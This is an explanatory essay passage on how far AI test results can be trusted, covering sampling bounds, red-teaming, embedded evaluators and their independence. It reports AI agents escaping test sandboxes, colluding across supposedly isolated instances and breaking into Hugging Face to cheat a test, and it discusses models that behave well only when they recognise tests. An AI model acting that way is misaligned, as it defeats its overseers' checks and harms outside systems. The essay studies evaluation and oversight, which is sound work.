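The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the assistant steals only in a situation that comes up once in a thousand uses, 300 randomly chosen trials have a 26% chance of including that situation at least once. Alice's two hundred small transfers give a bound of 1.5% on theft from small transfers but no bound on theft from large ones. Similarly worded trials also tell her less, since 300 rewordings of the same request are weaker evidence than 300 unrelated requests.

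The bound is weaker still if the assistant can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises nine in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only about 30 of the 300 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Bobble's testers wouldn't know this, because the 300 results would look the same either way.

Testers can learn more by searching for failures than by sampling ordinary tasks. In *red-teaming*, they try to make a system misbehave. If skilled people search hard and find nothing, that is better evidence that the system will behave well than the same number of routine trials. But it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how their attacks compare with the inputs the system will receive in use.

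Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about settings other than those tested. Running more trials in the same setting would tighten the bound but would not solve this problem.

### An escape and a shelved release

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR's August report on the break-in found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

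OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain the agents, but it didn't. Testing each agent separately would probably not have predicted how hundreds of them would behave once they could communicate.

According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were meant to have no outside connection and then got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had also found models acting beyond the limits of their tests. It noted that some of these evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot will treat an ordinary customer, but stronger evidence that the developers and testers who built these environments could not reliably predict what capable agents would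 do in them.

California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if there were close to 80 incidents, the break-in would be harder to dismiss as a freak event.

A forecast can also change a decision. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

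It is hard to say whether that forecast was accurate, because OpenAI held the model back and nobody can compare the test results with its behavior in public use. If OpenAI had released the model and it had caused no trouble, critics could have called the tests too strict. Developers therefore get more feedback on systems they wrongly release than on those they wrongly hold back, much as Gambetta and Hamill's taxi drivers never found out which of the passengers they refused were harmless.

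### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match his commitment. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Evaluators working inside a company could see how developers train and use a model, while an outsider given the finished model for a week can only test what it does.

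On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The commitments include internal controls, an internal team to make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator.

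Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

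Few evaluators have terms this good. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR at the top. Those in the middle see less but may publish without permission, while those at the bottom, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators and defined the categories of information it may redact.

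OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with the research labs METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access won't be comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluators get | What limits their reports |
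|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools close to those of internal risk assessors | Anthropic may redact certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

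METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to its employees.

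OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Six weeks inside the company is also more than most outside testers have had. But evaluators who can look only where OpenAI allows are less likely to find problems that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

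On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They would also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027. These dates are for setting up the system, so Alice can't yet learn anything about Bobble from an auditor's report under the accord.

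### Who checks the checkers

An evaluator that depends on a developer, most obviously for money, has reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in those companies.

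METR and Transluce avoid the payment problem but still depend on developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. A developer can also decline to renew access after an unwelcome report. Unlike Coleman's Hambros, which risked its own money when it vouched for the shipowner, an evaluator mainly risks its reputation and its chance of being invited back.

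Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and its spokesperson said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One described fear among his former colleagues, but OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even if the contract allows them to talk.

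Independent evaluators can still be wrong. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which by their own account had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Investigators will probably need such tools to follow the activity of a thousand agents, but they will also have to establish how far they can trust the tools.

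A reader can judge an evaluator partly by what it reveals about the conditions it worked under. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe these conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and send its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare the full report with the public one, though Alice still has to trust the committee.

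### What the public learns from a published result

The public sees much more of the evidence behind some assessments than others. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR could not say this of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, not only the categories it had described when it announced METR's access. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could have helped other developers advance faster.

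METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to describe what kinds of evidence it had left out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can't see that evidence to check whether they would interpret it differently, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

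Some reports also need the developer's approval. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't mean the teams changed the findings, but if a company can block a report and none appears, readers can't tell whether there was no evaluation or the company disliked the result.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for time to fix what outside assessors find before they publish it. A delay is sensible if a finding would help criminals, and security researchers often wait for the same reason. But by the time Alice reads the report, it may describe a version of the assistant that no longer exists. She would need to know whether anyone outside the company had tested the repaired version.

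She should also ask how many evaluations the company commissioned. The certificate described earlier, which 90% of sound developers and 10% of unsound ones obtain, was reliable enough for her when half of all developers were sound. Suppose that every developer commissions three independent evaluations of that quality and publishes only the best. An unsound developer gets at least one pass 27% of the time, and a sound one almost always does. The chance that a developer with a published pass is sound is then only 0.79, just below Alice's threshold. She would be wrong to hand over her savings on the strength of the published report, even if the evaluator made no mistakes.
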